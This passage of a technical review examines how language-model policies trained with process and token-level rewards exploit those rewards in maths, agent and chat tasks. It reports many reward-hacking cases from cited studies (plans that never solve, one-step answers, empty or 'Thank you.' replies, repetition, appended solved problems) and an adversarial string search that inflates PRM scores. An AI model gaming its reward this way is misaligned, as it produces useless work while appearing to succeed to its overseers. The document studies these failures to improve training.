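The team trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a solution as correct or not, and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. When the team summed the step scores, training of the seven-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. A second run that also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point. When the team used the minimum step score instead of the sum, both versions were stable for more than 200 steps.

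This is the clearest controlled comparison of the two rules, because both were tested with the same PRM and problems. It doesn't show that summing would always fail so quickly. Like Grad2Reward, PURE subtracts one average from the returns at all positions, so early steps, which get high returns under summing, are treated as good choices. A value function that had learned what usually follows an opening plan would correct for much of this. Gao and colleagues did use a value function, and their policy still collapsed when step scores were summed, but it did so by producing filler.

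The next table gives each model's average accuracy over the five benchmarks. Training for the last column used correct answers for a tenth of the problems and, for every problem, the minimum of the PRM's step scores.

| Model | Before | Right answers only | PRM only, minimum | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
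| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone roughly matched training on right answers and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the steps. Adding a few answers helped all three models. The rise from 49.3% to 53.3% comes mostly from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. All of these figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline.

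### Plans, single steps and "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of exploitation and traced each to a different part of the method.

When the return was the sum of step scores, the policy learned to think without solving. Asked to compute an expression with three trigonometric terms, one model wrote a seven-step plan that ended with an instruction to add up the results. Each step was reasonable as planning and scored well. The model never put in a number or attempted a solution, where mistakes would have lowered the sum.

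The policy began writing each response as one very long step when the team used a different baseline, which subtracted the average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.2 and two responses each total 0.6, a response with three steps drops to 0, while a response with one step drops only to 0.4. The PRM counted a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it put the whole solution to a triangle problem into a single step and got √545 instead of 30. A baseline computed per token removed this incentive.

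The third failure was an empty reply, or an irrelevant one such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM's input is only the question and the text so far, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no error and scores well as an opening. Using the minimum step score as the reward encourages the model to stop there, because each further step could lower the reward.

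This last failure ended every run that relied on the PRM alone. On the seven-billion-parameter maths model it came at about step 270, when the share of right answers, which the team recorded but did not reward, fell sharply while the PRM reward rose. Taking the minimum therefore delayed exploitation by more than 200 steps but did not prevent it. Cheng and colleagues' claim that the failure is inevitable with this kind of PRM seems too strong. The PRM lacks a score for completeness, but a model that processes text from left to right can still provide one. An ordinary preference reward model does this by scoring the response at its end marker, where it can detect that the response is over and the answer is missing.

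*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) confirms that taking the minimum step score does not fully solve the problem. It used PURE to train policies with two PRMs, one trained on step labels and one trained without them. In two runs with the label-trained PRM, the policy began exploiting it too early to be evaluated. On one model, both PRMs failed before training ended, but the policies exploited them in different ways. Both runs calculated the return the same way, so the difference must have come from the scores. With the PRM trained without labels, a smaller model reached an average accuracy four points higher than it did when trained on right answers.

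Rewards for right answers can also be exploited, because checking the final answer does not penalize repetition. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while still rewarding right answers on some problems. Training was stable until step 361, when long, repetitive responses containing the right answer first appeared, and it collapsed within five updates. The team attributes the collapse to these responses. The timing fits that explanation, but training still collapsed when they gave such responses no reward. They found that the policy had switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure missed. A separate cause of both the repetition and the collapse would produce much the same pattern.

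### Scores that add up to a probability

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scores mean as well as how they combine. Their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step *t*, given that it was sound until then. The probability *S*(*T*) that a solution of *T* steps never goes wrong is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

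$$r_t=\log(1-h(t)),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h(t))=\log S(T)$$

If the three steps of a solution have a 1%, 2% and 50% chance of going wrong, their rewards are −0.01, −0.02 and −0.69. These add up to −0.72, the logarithm of 0.49. Rewards are never positive, so filler cannot raise the total. A harmless repetition with a 0.1% risk lowers it by only 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, with log *S* as the potential. But the potential is not zero at the end of a response, so the shaping adds log *S*(*T*) to the objective. Without a reward for right answers, that term is the whole objective. CRM is better described as splitting a learned response score into rewards that sum to it. The policy can still exploit errors in the score, but not the way the method splits it.

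They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately with CRM, an ordinary PRM, and PQM, a model that learns to rank the steps within a solution, without checking any answers. With the PRM and PQM, reward and length rose together while accuracy fell. Repetition, measured as the share of two- and three-word sequences that had already occurred, came close to its maximum of 1 under both. One response solved most of an arithmetic sequence problem, then repeated the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" until it broke down into "Let9". Another switched from counting residents of a town to an unrelated question about a function, and repeated that. CRM's reward did not produce this behaviour.

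Further runs tested whether the logarithm alone was responsible. The averages below cover six maths benchmarks:

| Step reward | Sign | Length during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | positive | rose, with heavy repetition | 36.9% |
| Logarithm of the PRM score | negative | collapsed | 35.3% |
| 1 − *h*(*t*) | positive | collapsed | 36.8% |
| log(1 − *h*(*t*)), CRM | negative | stable | 48.5% |

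In the first two rows, the same scores led to endless text when they were positive and to very short text when the logarithm made them negative. If a PRM gives each correct step 0.9, taking the logarithm produces a total penalty of 1.05 for ten steps but only 0.11 for one. CRM avoids this because its training pushes the product over a whole correct solution towards 1, so a long solution need not get a larger penalty than a short one.

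In the third row, responses became shorter, even though 1 − *h*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and adding it up should favour longer ones. The paper doesn't explain this result, which shows that the sign of the rewards does not always predict what a policy will do. The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they look, since about half of CRM's lead over the PRM comes from the 30 problems of one competition, AIME 2024. Even so, CRM's average was higher than the 43.7% from training on right answers, which suggests that a score can be divided faithfully without hurting performance.

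### Exploitation without a sum

Step scores can fail even when training doesn't add them up. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The process reward model, AgentPRM, estimates the chance of eventually completing the task after each move. Training compared two possible moves at a time and favoured the one with the higher estimate, so a longer game could not accumulate more reward.

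The policy still exploited the PRM. The share of completed tasks began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the reward on held-out data kept rising. Choudhury investigates too little training data as a possible cause, since this PRM had learned from only 10,000 games. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all of their scores rose together. Retraining the PRM on games played by the latest policy worked better, raising success from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds. Changing the return could not have fixed this failure, because the PRM's estimates for individual moves were wrong.

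*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of fault with one type of PRM that writes out its judgment of each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. When the reward was the verdict alone, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test questions fell to nearly zero. This fault was in the score, and the team stopped it by allowing only one answer per response and no text after it.

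The other faults depended on how the step judgments entered the reward. One formula gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that were correct. The policy broke simple operations into many small steps, because a solution with three correct steps and one mistake has a share of 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into 30 raises the share to 97%. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps and then compared it with the average over all steps in the group. Ten correct steps received 0.1 each and a single correct step received 1, so the policy put whole solutions into one step. Of the four formulas Rahman and colleagues tried, the first ended with the lowest accuracy. With the same model and task, the policy wrote more or fewer steps depending on which the formula rewarded.

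### Longer loops outside mathematics

Most of these experiments trained models with at most seven billion parameters on maths problems, where checking answers makes exploitation easy to notice. Larger models may need less help from step scores, or they may find loopholes faster, and we can't tell which from these runs. Experiments on other tasks show signs of the same behaviour, but they had fewer controls.

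*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, adding a process reward for good working habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its allowance before committing to a result, much like the maths policies that planned without solving. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The final score on the first three kinds of task was then 0.568, close to the 0.559 from a run that rewarded only the finished edit.

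*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of other models' answers and rewarded it for matching critiques by people. The first version of the reward measured how many of the points in the human critiques the model had covered. Adding text could never lower this score, and the model wrote too many critiques. A second version also took into account points that people had not made. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the reward for correct judgments fell. The team then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. This fix targets one kind of filler, and a policy can get around such a check by repeating itself in different words, as the maths policy began to do.

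## Training on implicit token rewards, and what developers of large models report

The PRMs in the last section mostly learned from labelled steps. A DPO model or an implicit PRM doesn't need these labels. At its optimum, its token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, so filler raises the total only if that score favours it. Real models don't reach that optimum, and reinforcement learning pushes a policy to exploit the remaining errors.

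### DPO rewards inside PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, proposed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It trains a DPO model on preference pairs, freezes it, and uses its token rewards to train a separate policy with PPO. The reward for token *t* is:

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}\beta_3\,r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

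The first term is DPO's token reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. The third is a score from an ordinary reward model, placed on the last token.

Without the third term, the reference probabilities cancel when β₁ equals β₂, and each token's reward is β log(π_dpo/π). The expected total is minus β times the divergence between the policy and the DPO model, so the best policy is the DPO model itself. If β₁ is smaller than β₂, the best policy is a blend of the DPO and reference models, and if it is larger, the best policy exaggerates the difference between them. The token rewards alone therefore contain no preferences that the DPO model hasn't already learned. If RTO does better than DPO, the improvement must come from the ordinary reward model, the choice of weights, or the path that training takes before it reaches the optimum.

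RTO did do better. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on two benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for length or style:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.6% | 13.2% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 12.2% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| PPO, one score per response | 12.9% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
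| RTO | 22.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% | 20.3% |

The adjustments reduce RTO's lead over PPO from 9.6 points to 7.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 5.8 to 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Length and style may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. But the team says the ordinary score on the last token helps prevent extremely long or short responses, which suggests that DPO's rewards don't control length well by themselves.

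This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the score, because the two policies learned from different scores. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO used a DPO model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Giving PPO the sum of the same DPO rewards on the last token would separate the effect of dividing the score from the effect of changing it.

Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data, and offer a theoretical reason. In their example, a response has three tokens, with two options for each. A learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all eight responses, but with token rewards it needs at most four. The proof assumes that each reward is the log-probability of the token under an ideal policy, which reveals where a response first goes wrong. The advantage comes from this information rather than from having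 a reward at every token, since an equally faithful split that put the whole score on the last token would not help.

### A reward model that learns with the policy

RTO's DPO model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can drift towards text that the DPO model scores inaccurately. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduces PRIME, which keeps updating its reward model, an implicit process reward model (PRM). The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy serves as the reference, so every token reward is initially zero.

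In each round, the policy writes several responses to a problem and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong. The PRM trains on these fresh responses. With *r*ₜ as a token's log-ratio, its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(\sum_t r_t\big) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\log\sigma\big(-\sum_t r_t\big) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

This raises the total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The PRM's log-ratios also serve as token rewards for the policy. According to Wang and colleagues, each token's advantage combines the return from these rewards with the checked result, using the other responses to the same problem as a baseline. If one of four responses is right, the checked result adds 1 to the advantage of each token in that response and subtracts 0.33 from the advantage of each token in the wrong ones.

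PRIME therefore adds a learned total to the verifiable reward instead of dividing that reward among tokens. Both rewards are higher for correct answers as long as the PRM ranks responses correctly, but if it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, the policy can gain learned reward by giving the wrong answer.

A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 15.1% higher on average across reasoning benchmarks after PRIME training than before. That gain includes the effect of rewarding correct answers, which often raises accuracy even without token rewards. Runs with a frozen process reward model (PRM) give more useful evidence on exploitation. The frozen PRM was highly accurate on the policy's responses at first but became less accurate as training went on. A PRM updated during training became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. The paper attributes the frozen PRM's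 decline to overoptimization and a shift in the policy's text.

A PRM can lose accuracy because the policy has learned to exploit its errors, or because the policy now produces text unlike the PRM's training data. Either way, the result supports updating the PRM. It doesn't show whether token rewards are easier to exploit than a single learned score, because both PRMs supplied token rewards.

Updating the PRM can also fail to correct the rewards of individual tokens. If the policy finds text that gets a high total reward with a wrong answer, that text becomes a training example and the PRM learns to lower its total. But the label doesn't identify the responsible tokens, so the PRM can lower the total by cutting the rewards of other tokens. Padding in a response with the right answer is even harder to correct, because the checker labels the whole response as right. The policy could keep getting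 reward for useless tokens as long as its answers stayed correct.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises the related objection that implicit PRMs train on totals for complete responses but then score partial ones. The identity from the theory section partly answers this objection by showing what the partial sums mean.

PRIME needs answers that can be marked right or wrong, and most preference data lacks such labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents by training the PRM on pairs of complete attempts at a task, as DPO does. Its reference model is the previous version of the policy, so the baseline for rewards changes during training, and the same action can earn a different reward later.

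### Probability and value

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue against using log-ratios as token rewards. They object that the trained model has to use the same probabilities to predict text and to judge it, so a confident mistake can receive a high reward, and that dividing by the reference model's probability can produce extreme values. In their example, a school-level maths problem, DPO gives large rewards to line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, but not to the amounts of money that make one answer right and the other wrong.

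The first objection is less decisive than it sounds, because a log-ratio measures a change in probability. A token to which both models assign a probability near 1 therefore gets a reward near zero. The second objection is consistent with the *Se-DPO* finding that rewards vary most where the reference model is uncertain. The line breaks are a single example, and the team rescaled the rewards before plotting them.

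Their alternative, Q-RM, drops the reference model and uses a model's raw logits as token scores. With *Z*ₜ as the logit of token *t*, it trains on preference pairs by comparing averages:

$$P(y^w\succ y^l)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_t Z^w_t-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_t Z^l_t\right]-\gamma\right)$$

Here γ is a fixed margin. In PPO, a token's advantage is its rescaled logit minus a KL penalty and the value function's estimate. The method treats each logit as an estimate of the total reward that follows, so it doesn't add up later scores.

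Chen and colleagues prove that this is justified if the logits belong to an optimal policy. But their training loss omits the step that normalizes logits into probabilities, on the assumption that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic. The resulting loss constrains only the average logit, so a token's logit need not reflect what comes after it. Q-RM avoids the problems of the log-ratio, but how to divide a response score among tokens remains ambiguous.

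The experiments are nonetheless favourable. All the reward models below started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same data, and the policy was a three-billion-parameter Llama. The maths columns show average accuracy on two benchmarks, and the chat columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than PPO, with no value function.

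| Source of reward | Maths, PPO | Maths, REINFORCE | Chat, PPO | Chat, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% | 24.3% | 26.5% |
| Attention Based Credit | 46.7% | 45.8% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Implicit PRM | 47.0% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 24.4% |
| DPO log-ratios | 48.0% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 24.5% |
| Preference-grounded guidance | 48.5% | 47.1% | 26.5% | 25.4% |
| Q-RM | 52.6% | 53.3% | 26.1% | 27.1% |

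Log-ratio rewards did better than a single score when the policy was trained with PPO, but worse with REINFORCE. Q-RM was clearly ahead on maths. On chat the margins were small, and with PPO it did worse than preference-grounded guidance, an older method that also averages learned token scores.

The PPO settings put the single score at a disadvantage because they discount later rewards by 10% per token. Fifty tokens before the end of a response, a score given at the end counts for only about 0.5% of its value. Q-RM avoids this because it ignores later rewards. The discount may explain part of Q-RM's reported twelvefold gain in sample efficiency over a single score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. If the REINFORCE runs had no discount, it can't explain Q-RM's lead in those runs.

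The single-score and DPO reward models ranked pairs of answers more accurately than Q-RM did but trained worse policies. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training, and for the same reason the paraphrase results from Razin and colleagues may not carry over to a policy. Accuracy on maths rose, so gross exploitation of Q-RM is unlikely, but the comparison leaves out response length.

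### Signals that bunch up or become unstable

A log-ratio can also fail by giving almost all the credit to a few tokens. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) studied this in *ARCA*, using models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. The runs used GRPO on maths problems with checkable answers. Each token's weight was its share of some signal, such as its surprisal (minus the log-probability of the token), the fall in the policy's entropy after the token, or the absolute log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The weights added up to 1 over the response.

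With log-ratio weights, the credit was as concentrated as if 5.5% of the tokens had shared it equally. ARCA instead measures how much the added matrices change the network's internal state at each token, and it spread the credit over an effective 33%. Equal weights gave the highest accuracy, but accuracy didn't always fall as the credit became more concentrated:

| Token weights | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy |
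|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 62.0% |
| ARCA | 33.4% | 59.0% |
| Fall in entropy | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| Log-ratio | 5.5% | 56.5% |
| Surprisal | 5.2% | 52.0% |

These figures come from one run per method, with 100 updates and 200 test questions, so a gap of three points is only six questions. They also don't show that LoRA caused the concentration. Lafuente-Mercado's argument is consistent with weights that become either nearly equal or extremely concentrated, and no run trained the full network. Surprisal, which doesn't depend on the reference model, was just as concentrated. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, which leaves nearly all of the surprisal on the rest. The experiment shows that a token signal can look selective without improving on equal credit, but it doesn't measure exploitation.

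*S2T-RLHF*, which divides a preference score among sentences before weighting the tokens, tested stability more directly. It compared its method with Attention Based Credit and with SCAR, which credits tokens by their marginal effect on the score. At about three times the paper's usual learning rate, policies trained with those two methods moved steadily away from the reference model, and their training reward fell below zero. The sentence-based method kept its reward stable. The failed policies weren't exploiting the reward, since it fell. The paper attributes the failure to noisy credit, which is plausible, though the evidence is a single illustrative run.

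At the ordinary learning rate, the sentence-based method earned a higher training reward than PPO with one score. A larger reward model not used in training also preferred the sentence-based method's answers, by 51.1% to 39.5%. This agreement is evidence against exploitation, but weaker evidence than human ratings would be, because both reward models come from the same family and may share the same biases.

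*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It reports that in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, the standard deviation in token length is 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. It concludes that step-level signals are noisier and that models can exploit them more easily with verbose, empty steps.

The numbers can't support that conclusion, because they describe the length of existing text, not the rewards or the behaviour of a trained policy. The lower variation reported for whole solutions is also puzzling, since a ten-step solution should vary about three times as much as a single step if steps vary in length independently. The lower figure may refer to the average step length in each solution, which would vary less because averaging smooths out differences. The survey also rates outcome reward models as the hardest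 to exploit because they rely on true answers. That reason applies to an answer checker, but not to a learned preference score, which policies exploited in the summarization runs in the first section.

### What developers say about large runs

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, its reasoning model, lists process rewards among the approaches that failed, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, DeepSeek considers exploitation inevitable once a learned process reward model (PRM) is used in training, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. Long solutions make labelling harder, and R1's average about 23,000 tokens on one 2025 maths competition, according to Zhang. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking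 finished answers and guiding a search.

The third reason also applies to learned scores for whole answers, which DeepSeek avoided when it trained R1-Zero because of the same risk. The report's September 2025 revision adds an example from R1's training. DeepSeek used preference reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use led to exploitation, with the reward rising while performance on programming contests fell. Those models gave one score per response, so dividing the score among steps can't have been the cause.

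A year before R1, DeepSeek had reported in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper that a small model trained with GRPO did better with a score for each step than with one score per solution. The method normalized the step scores within each group before summing the scores still to come, so a below-average step lowered the return. This weakens the incentive to add low-scoring filler, which Gao and colleagues found with raw sums, although a model could still raise its return by adding above-average steps.

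Other developers' reports also give partial evidence. Moonshot AI's January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5 describes a simple training method that works without process reward models, but this doesn't show that such models would have failed. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a success with token-level signals, though they came from a teacher model, not a preference score. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this method, on-policy distillation, gave better results than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the computation.

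These reports disclose too little to settle why a method worked or failed. DeepSeek didn't specify how it combined the step scores in its failed attempt, and the experiments in the last section show that this choice can determine whether training collapses within a few dozen updates or lasts for hundreds. It also didn't compare that run with one that used the same scores undivided. Companies can keep successful methods secret, so a report that doesn't mention token rewards is not evidence that the developer doesn't use them.

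Final benchmark scores can also hide exploitation, because developers choose which checkpoint to evaluate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports running each combination of reward and policy three times and, where a policy began to exploit the reward, taking the accuracy from the last checkpoint saved before that happened. Without that note, the scores would look like the result of stable training.

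## One study that tests the same process reward models in three ways

Testing a PRM on existing text takes much less compute than training a policy and waiting for it to fail. But most studies do only one or the other, so they can't show whether the first test predicts the result of training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did both, and also searched for text that raises the scores.

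They tested two families of open PRMs for maths. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in 1.5 and 7 billion parameter sizes, estimates the chance of success after each step, so the team used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score. Neither rule adds up the scores, and GRPO gave every token of a solution the same advantage in training. Any failure therefore comes from the step scores or the choice of which one to use, not from dividing a score among tokens.

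### Edits to finished solutions

For the first test, the team built PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people had marked the errors. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit. Four keep the meaning and should leave the score alone, while the other four damage the reasoning or its link to the question and should lower it. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1:

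| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording moved most scores by less than 0.1. The damaging edits had mixed effects. A false assumption usually lowered the Qwen model's score but usually didn't lower the Skywork model's. Qwen's drops were close to all or nothing, with many scores falling by 1 and others hardly moving. If every score either fell by 1 or stayed the same, an average drop of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the false assumptions had no effect.

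It is unclear which model better detects an unrelated question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly fails to detect it, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

Some of the edits that the models did not penalize may also be harmless. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. The stability under rewording may be overstated too, because the team checked by hand only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5 and removed any with a confounding change. This check could remove large score changes but not small ones.

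Tiwari and colleagues kept the steps and changed only the words inside them. Other harmless edits do move the scores. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added steps that only restated or rechecked earlier work, and the Qwen model's score rose by more than a tenth of its value in 47.6% of solutions. Changing the order of the steps had the same effect on a Skywork model in 30.2% of solutions.

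How easy a PRM looks to inflate also depends on how step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues treat a solution's score as the average over its steps, which high-scoring restatements can raise. Restatements can't raise the lowest step score, so the same PRM can look robust if the minimum is used instead.

### A search for high-scoring text

The second test used an automated search for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The team ran the search on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME maths competition, then tried the strings it found on eight from 2025. The small Skywork model's average score for the 2025 solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose from 0.32 to 0.39 at best, and the Qwen model's showed no clear rise.

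Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the use of the lowest step score. That is plausible, because a string would have to change how the PRM scores the flawed step. But the best score the search found for Qwen on the 2024 solutions was 0.44, below the 0.66 that the same solutions got with nothing added. The search probably worked badly if it couldn't match an empty string, so its failure is weak evidence that no successful string exists. The team also placed the strings before the solution for Qwen, whereas for Skywork it placed them after the solution, where the score that counts is computed.

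### Training on the scores alone

In the third test, the team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one right answer out of 30. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply contains no mistake that could lower its score. The same is true of the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues' policies ended up giving when trained on the lowest step score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a milder version of the problem, in which a seven-billion-parameter policy began correct derivations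 but didn't finish them.

The lowest-score rule can't be the whole cause, because a one-step reply gets the same score whether the developer takes the lowest, the last or the average. What the PRM predicts matters more. A polite opening contains no errors, so a PRM that checks steps for errors should not penalize it, but one that estimates the chance of success should give it a low score on a hard problem. This may be why the policy trained with the Skywork PRM kept writing full solutions.

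### Rewording the trained policy's solutions

A policy can reason better and still get the wrong answer, so flat accuracy doesn't prove that the reward from the Skywork PRM was undeserved. To separate reasoning from phrasing, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. If the reward came from better reasoning, the rewording shouldn't remove it.

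| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style the part of the gain that rewording removed:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

This calculation assumes that rewording the starting policy's solutions would not have changed their score, but the team did not reword them. The share of the gain attributed to style would be 31% if rewording had lowered that score to 0.200, and 56% if it had raised it to 0.300.

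Such a change is likely. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text also changes others, for example by correcting typos. They found that this can substantially bias estimates of what a reward model responds to. They therefore compare one rewritten text with another, so that the side effects cancel. The equivalent here would be to reword both policies' solutions.

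The other 57% of the gain may not reflect better mathematics, because rewording preserves the number of steps, their order and the amount of detail, and a PRM may reward any of these in a wrong solution. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain could be undeserved. The 43% is therefore better read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain depended on exact phrasing.

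### Why the fixed-text tests gave little warning

An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack* contained only the edits to fixed solutions, and concluded that PRMs are generally robust to superficial changes such as rewording. Yet rewording cost the trained policy's solutions 0.169, about eight times the average drop on the benchmark. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models, since only the Qwen PRM went through all three tests:

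| PRM | Rewording fixed solutions | Token search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | not tested | score tripled | reward above 0.8, accuracy 4% at most |
| Skywork 7B | −0.02 | slight rise | not tested |
| Qwen 7B | −0.01 | no clear rise | reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The small Skywork model may be more sensitive to wording than the large one. But a single model could also produce both results, because a policy can find rewordings that score well above average even when the average effect is small. On the benchmark, the score changes caused by rewording had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the larger Skywork model. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 16 rewordings would score about 0.09 above the average one, and training can repeat that selection hundreds of times.

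GRPO also magnifies small differences in score because it divides by the standard deviation. If two equally wrong solutions score 0.50 and 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. On problems that the policy almost never solves, differences in wording between wrong solutions may supply much of the training signal. The resulting text also differs from the text in the benchmark. Park and colleagues saw a similar contrast with DPO, whose reward was correlated with length mainly on the policy's own answers.

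The conflict for the Qwen PRM has a simpler explanation. All eight edits and the token search left the reasoning in place, so a flawed step could still lower the score, but a policy can leave the reasoning out. Cutting solutions off after their first sentence and comparing the scores would have been an easy way to test this. In the benchmark, removing the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07, which suggests that text needn't address any particular problem to score well.

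Singh and colleagues found that another kind of test can also be falsely reassuring. They used fixed batches of solutions to check whether step rewards pushed the policy in the direction that should improve accuracy. In a run that gave these rewards a high weight, the agreement stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They suspect the policy over-optimized the reward.

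### Fluency or leniency

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That seems too broad. The Qwen model lowered its scores by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, and the stock sentence succeeded by avoiding errors, which doesn't require particular fluency.

Leniency explains more. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgments, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that the Qwen PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of incorrect ones. They blame unbalanced training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct. They also prove that wrongly accepted solutions do more lasting damage than wrongly rejected ones when a developer samples many solutions and picks one that the reward model accepts. If a share *p* of the samples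 is right, and the model accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If the PRM accepts 10% of wrong solutions, this chance is at most 29% when *p* is 4%, and at most 91% when *p* is 50%. The same PRM is therefore much less reliable on problems that the policy rarely solves, and training makes this worse by producing more of whatever the PRM wrongly accepts.

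### Other policies, problems and reward mixes

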